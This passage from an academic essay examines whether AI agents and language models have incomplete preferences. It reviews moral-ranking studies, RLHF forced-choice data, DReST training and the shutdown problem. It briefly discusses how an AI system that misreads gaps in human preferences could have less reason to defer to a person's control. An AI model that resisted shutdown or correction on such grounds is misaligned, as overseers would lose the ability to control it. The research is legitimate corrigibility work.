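Changing the order of the two stories gave a different ranking, or different inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed the first and third tests, and their moral rankings were nearly the same. For three of the four, the average ranking did not match any of the 12 sets. Averaging can therefore make an agent's preferences look more orderly than they are in any particular situation. This is also a reason to be cautious about the rankings that Chawla and colleagues found, to the extent that those rankings combine answers to different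 wordings.

Neither study tests Completeness. In Wasson and colleagues' first test, a model counts as ranking one violation at least as high as another if the model picks that violation at least half the time. At least one violation in any pair must meet that standard, so every pair counts as ranked, as in Hammond's definitions. The 90% test is more informative, because a failure can mean a model is undecided about some pair. DeepSeek passed the first test on nine sets and the 90% test on none. Its undecided pairs could be gaps, near-ties or errors, and the stories don't separate these possibilities because they raise or lower the severity of both options together.

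The same problem affects claims that preferences become more complete as language models grow. According to Chawla and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) fitted forced choices to a single noisy ranking. With this method, a larger model may look more decisive because it makes fewer errors or reacts less to wording, neither of which would mean that it had formed a preference where it previously had none. A "completeness index" can be an even worse test of the completeness axiom if it only measures whether the model picked one of the options offered, since a model that picked at random would score perfectly.

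### Training, questions and losses

Forced choices can also shape the preferences that a model acquires. To align language models with human values, developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and then adjust the language model to score well. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that these people usually can't say that two answers are incomparable. They prove that if someone has to choose between answers she finds incomparable, her choices will look irrational in the data the system learns from, because she may choose differently when she sees the same pair again.

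This matters in their model because an AI system is always willing to defer to a fully rational person. With a less rational person, it stays under her control only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what she wants. A system that mistakes gaps in her preferences for irrationality could therefore have less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems should allow for incomplete preferences. For the shutdown problem itself, they give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, which violates Continuity rather than Completeness.

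None of these experiments shows an agent completing its preferences because it kept losing by its own standards. DReST agents choose at random between lengths because their reward encourages it. In the same example grid, the conventional reward produced agents that almost always chose the longer run because it contained the more valuable coin. The training determined both whether there was a gap and, if there was none, which length the agent chose. Changing the order or wording of a question sometimes changed the language models' rankings.

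Researchers could test the effect of losses directly. They could take a model with a well-established gap between A and B, put it through Chang's simple pump many times, and penalise it only when it ended up with A− after giving up A. They could then repeatedly offer it A or B with no earlier choices. If it had learned something like Thornley's policy, it would still sometimes choose A and sometimes B. If it now always chose the same one, even over a slightly improved version of the other, it would have filled the gap. Repeating the experiment with many copies of the model would show whether they all filled it in the same way.
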